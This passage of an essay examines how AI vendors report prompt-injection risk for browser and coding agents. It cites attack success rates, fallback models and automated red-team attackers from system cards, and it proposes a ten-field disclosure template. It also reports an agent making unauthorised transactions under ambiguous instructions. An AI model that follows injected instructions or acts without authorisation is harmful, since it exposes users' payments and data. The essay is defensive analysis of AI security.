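In contrast to the coverage of Atlas, a July 2026 headline in The Decoder read *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article reported that attacks on Anthropic's new model failed in all 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%. A reader who saw only the headline would credit the model with a result that depended on the software around it.

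By the rule of three, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent with attackers being able to break about 2% of similar scenarios. Soon afterward, in September, Anthropic published a browser test of a related product in which one attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 with auto mode on. The attack succeeded after the session had fallen back to an older model.

Opus 5's other headline figure also changed. The Decoder reported that attackers had a 2.0% success rate against the model within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, because Anthropic's reported results now covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and for the first time included answers from fallback models. Opus 5 had not become weaker, but a customer who wrote "2.0%" in a risk register in July had an out-of-date figure within weeks.

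Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, made a related complaint about Anthropic's June system card. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Anthropic did report that the new model and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection, but quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and consider this an industry-wide problem.

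The September card has less of this problem. Its summary correctly calls Fable 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model on Gray Swan's benchmark. But only the coding results, some 80 pages later, show that the first automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against it, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5.

### How makers of medical devices do it

Other industries have dealt with the same difficulty. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance and then works through these steps:

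1. Reduce each risk in a fixed order of preference. Safer design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, and then safety information and training for users.
2. Judge each remaining risk against the criteria, and then judge all of them together.
3. If the overall risk is acceptable, tell users about the significant remaining risks in the documents that come with the device.
4. Collect reports from production and use, and reopen the assessment if they reveal something new.

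Warnings are the last option within the first step because they depend on the user heeding them. By that standard, telling people to read confirmation requests carefully is acceptable only after the vendor has reduced the risk as far as it can through design.

The comparison with infusion pumps is limited because attackers read system cards and adapt, whereas a pump doesn't become more likely to fail when someone studies its manual. A statement about an agent's risk therefore needs an expiry date, though one about a pump may not.

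### A disclosure template

A vendor could state an agent's residual risk in ten fields:

| Field | What the vendor states |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, settings and safeguards, and which fallback models answered what share of requests |
| Attacker | What the attacker knew, what feedback it got, and how many attempts it made per scenario |
| Rates | Successes per attempt and per scenario, with the raw counts and 95% intervals |
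| Severity | How many successes led to payment, deletion, disclosure or something milder |
| Gaps | Settings, tools and kinds of attack that the tests left out |
| Permissions | Actions the vendor advises customers not to let the agent take alone |
| Customer's controls | Limits that the customer has to build or switch on |
| Security boundary | Whether the vendor treats a bypass of each safeguard as a vulnerability |
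| Dates | When the tests took place, and when the vendor will repeat them |
| Announcements | How, and how quickly, the vendor will tell customers about failures and corrections |

Vendors should state the **configuration** first, because a product's name doesn't identify it. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding agent Codex kept the July version under the same name. One name can also cover fallback models. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 has two, Opus 5 for blocked biology requests and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

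A model's settings can affect the risk as much as the choice of model. Anthropic disclosed in September that some of Gray Swan's earlier test runs were labeled as done without step-by-step reasoning when the models had in fact used it. In the corrected results, the stronger automated attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 19.47% of attempts with reasoning on and 40.30% with it off. A customer who switched reasoning off to get faster answers could double the attacker's success rate without knowing it.

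The **attacker** field keeps a strong test from looking worse than a weak one. OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas could read the agent's private reasoning, which no outsider can do, and rehearse each attack in a simulator. Customers would overestimate the danger if OpenAI published this attacker's success rate without describing those advantages, and would underestimate the danger of a rival's agent if the rival published a lower rate without saying that it tested only a fixed list of old attacks.

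Vendors already know how to report uncertainty in their rates. Anthropic's card, for example, gives a margin of error for its tests of election questions but not for its tests of prompt injection. Raw counts are also useful because customers can use them to calculate an interval with a different method.

On **severity**, Anthropic says it manually checked every successful attack in its browser test and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. That is helpful, but the term needs a definition. A vendor might rate sending someone's meeting schedule to a stranger as low severity, while a hospital might consider it a reportable breach. If vendors reported counts by type of harm, each customer could rank the harms itself.

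The **gaps** should include harm an agent causes without an attacker, which a prompt injection test doesn't measure. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files. Every task could be completed safely, but even with the default policy on when to ask for confirmation, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so this figure doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use. But a buyer who wants to let an agent pay invoices needs it alongside the injection rate.

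Advice about permissions works best when the vendor builds it into the product. Jeffrey reports in *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* that Anthropic blocked financial services sites by default when it first tested Claude for Chrome in 2025. A default block is far clearer than telling users to be careful with money. For an accounts-payable product, the vendor might write that the assistant should never activate new bank details by itself.

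The **customer's controls** need the same precision. An administrator can act on "block all network destinations except these four" but not on "use appropriate safeguards." This field also makes clear, before any theft, who is responsible for installing the control that would stop it.

In the **security boundary** field, the vendor states how far it trusts its own safeguard. Anthropic told Johann Rehberger that the boundary is isolation, not auto mode's classifier. This was useful to customers, but they learned it from a researcher's account of a closed bug report. Google has offered up to $20,000 for reports of breaches in the security boundaries of Chrome's agent, and Microsoft catalogued EchoLeak as a vulnerability. If a vendor won't accept a bypass of a safeguard as a bug, customers shouldn't rely on that safeguard.

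The vendor should set a date for the next test and also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, a fallback model or a safeguard, because any of these changes can immediately alter the rates.

OpenAI already has a workable format for announcements, the dated change log that opens Astra's card. It records, for example, that OpenAI corrected its health results after finding a mistake in the test settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a change log too. Such a log could also list successful attacks on the product after launch. Customers would still need a direct message about serious attacks, since few people reread a system card.

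### Two statements from the same results

Suppose a company is considering Claude Fable 5.1 as a coding agent. Using only figures from Anthropic's September card, a careless marketing department could write:

> Fable 5.1 is the most robust Claude model to date on a leading external benchmark. In a coding stress test against a powerful automated attacker, it answered 2,826 requests without one successful attack. The attack success rate in browsing was zero with auto mode on.

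Every sentence is accurate. But the 2,826 requests are only those that Fable 5.1 answered itself, and the browser result says nothing about coding. A full statement from the same card, with Anthropic's published advice on auto mode added, might read:

> Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 in coding work, with results published on 1 September 2026. The tests ran with reasoning, misuse classifiers and injection probes on, but without auto mode's check on actions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. An automated attacker, trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, made 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, and at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios (95% interval: 77% to 96%). Most real attackers know less and get fewer attempts, so 12.8% is not the chance that the next attack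 will work. The tests counted injected instructions but not forged data, and the results are not broken down by severity. A person should review high-stakes changes to production systems, and customers should isolate the agent and restrict its network access. Anthropic regards that isolation, not auto mode's classifier, as the security boundary.

The second statement, which takes about a minute to read, contains worse figures than the first, but it also says that the newest model itself withstood the attacker. A customer could therefore ask whether the agent can refuse a blocked request instead of passing it to Opus 4.8.

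The interval understates the uncertainty because the 40 scenarios weren't chosen at random. The statement gives no interval for the 12.8% because the published totals don't allow a good one. Treating all 8,000 attempts as independent would give 12.1% to 13.5%, but that ignores the clustering of successes. Anthropic could make a better interval possible by publishing the number of successes in each scenario.

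Anthropic would also have to fill in the date of the next test and how it will announce failures, since test results can't provide either.

### Objections to publishing more

**Vendors can publish rates without publishing the attacks.** Anthropic and OpenAI already do this, keeping most of the attack texts private. Disclosing some of the other fields does carry a risk. If a vendor reveals that an agent is weakest when it works through a screen, or that an older model answers certain requests, attackers may focus on those weaknesses. But attackers can also find them by buying the product and experimenting, which ordinary customers don't have the skill or time to do. A vendor can reasonably withhold details of a flaw until it has a fix, but not the existence of a fallback model that customers are paying to rely on.

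**Vendors' tests aren't comparable.** This is often true, but the template would at least show buyers how the tests differ, which percentages alone don't. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rates within 15 attempts were 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra. The two tests used 1,804 and 1,810 attacks from the same competitions. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without safeguards specific to prompt injection, whereas Astra had its safeguards on. Since safeguards should help, they are unlikely to explain why Fable 5.1 did better. Other differences might, such as which vendor's models the contestants had in mind when they wrote the attacks.

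Vendors can also keep their own results comparable over time by running the old test alongside the new one for at least one release, as Anthropic did with Gray Swan's two coding attackers.

**The vendor that discloses most gets the worst press.** In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards for Claude for Chrome had cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. TechSpot put the remaining 11% in its headline, and Simon Willison called it "catastrophic". That November, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* added that the model still fell to strong attacks "alarmingly often", while some rivals had rates as high as 92%. In May 2026, a headline about Claude Opus 4.8 gave an attack success rate of 31.5%, although the rate with safeguards on was 0.5%.

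Vendors have an incentive not to publish attack success rates, because a vendor that publishes none can't get a headline like these. But withholding the rate doesn't guarantee good coverage. OpenAI's December 2025 post contained no attack success rate, and reporters still wrote that AI browsers might never be safe. Disclosure doesn't always lead to bad coverage either, since Anthropic's own figures led to the "may have solved" headline.

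Vendors can make selective quotation harder by giving the attack success rates with and without safeguards in the same sentence: "Attackers succeeded 31.5% of the time against the model alone and 0.5% with our safeguards on." Customers need both rates because a developer who builds on the model without those safeguards faces something closer to the first, while the second is more relevant to a buyer of the protected product. The gap also shows how much protection a customer would lose if someone turned the safeguards off.

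The incentive would matter less if every vendor had to answer the same questions. Large customers could ask these questions before they buy, and lawmakers could require vendors to answer them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a statement of this kind, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of those systems must judge the residual risk acceptable and supply instructions for use that state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. The high-risk list covers an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not an accounts-payable assistant.

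The Act originally applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Vendors and customers should confirm which date now applies to their systems before planning around it.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. Developers of the most powerful models must also carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. These duties don't require developers to publish an attack success rate for a particular agent product.

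Anthropic's compliance framework covers both the code of practice for these EU duties and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft of two payments from an accounts-payable department falls far below that threshold.

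The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). If that liability covered a hijacked agent leaking a supplier's bank details, developers would have a strong reason to state which permissions they advise against. They might also write warnings so broad that customers learned nothing from them. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

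For now, a customer's best tool is its contract. The accounts-payable company could ask each bidder to complete the ten fields for an agent that reads mail through structured tools and pays through a bank's website. "Not tested" would be an acceptable answer, but the company should then assume that every attack in that setting will succeed, and rely only on its own caps. A vendor with good safeguards would have a commercial reason to run the missing test.
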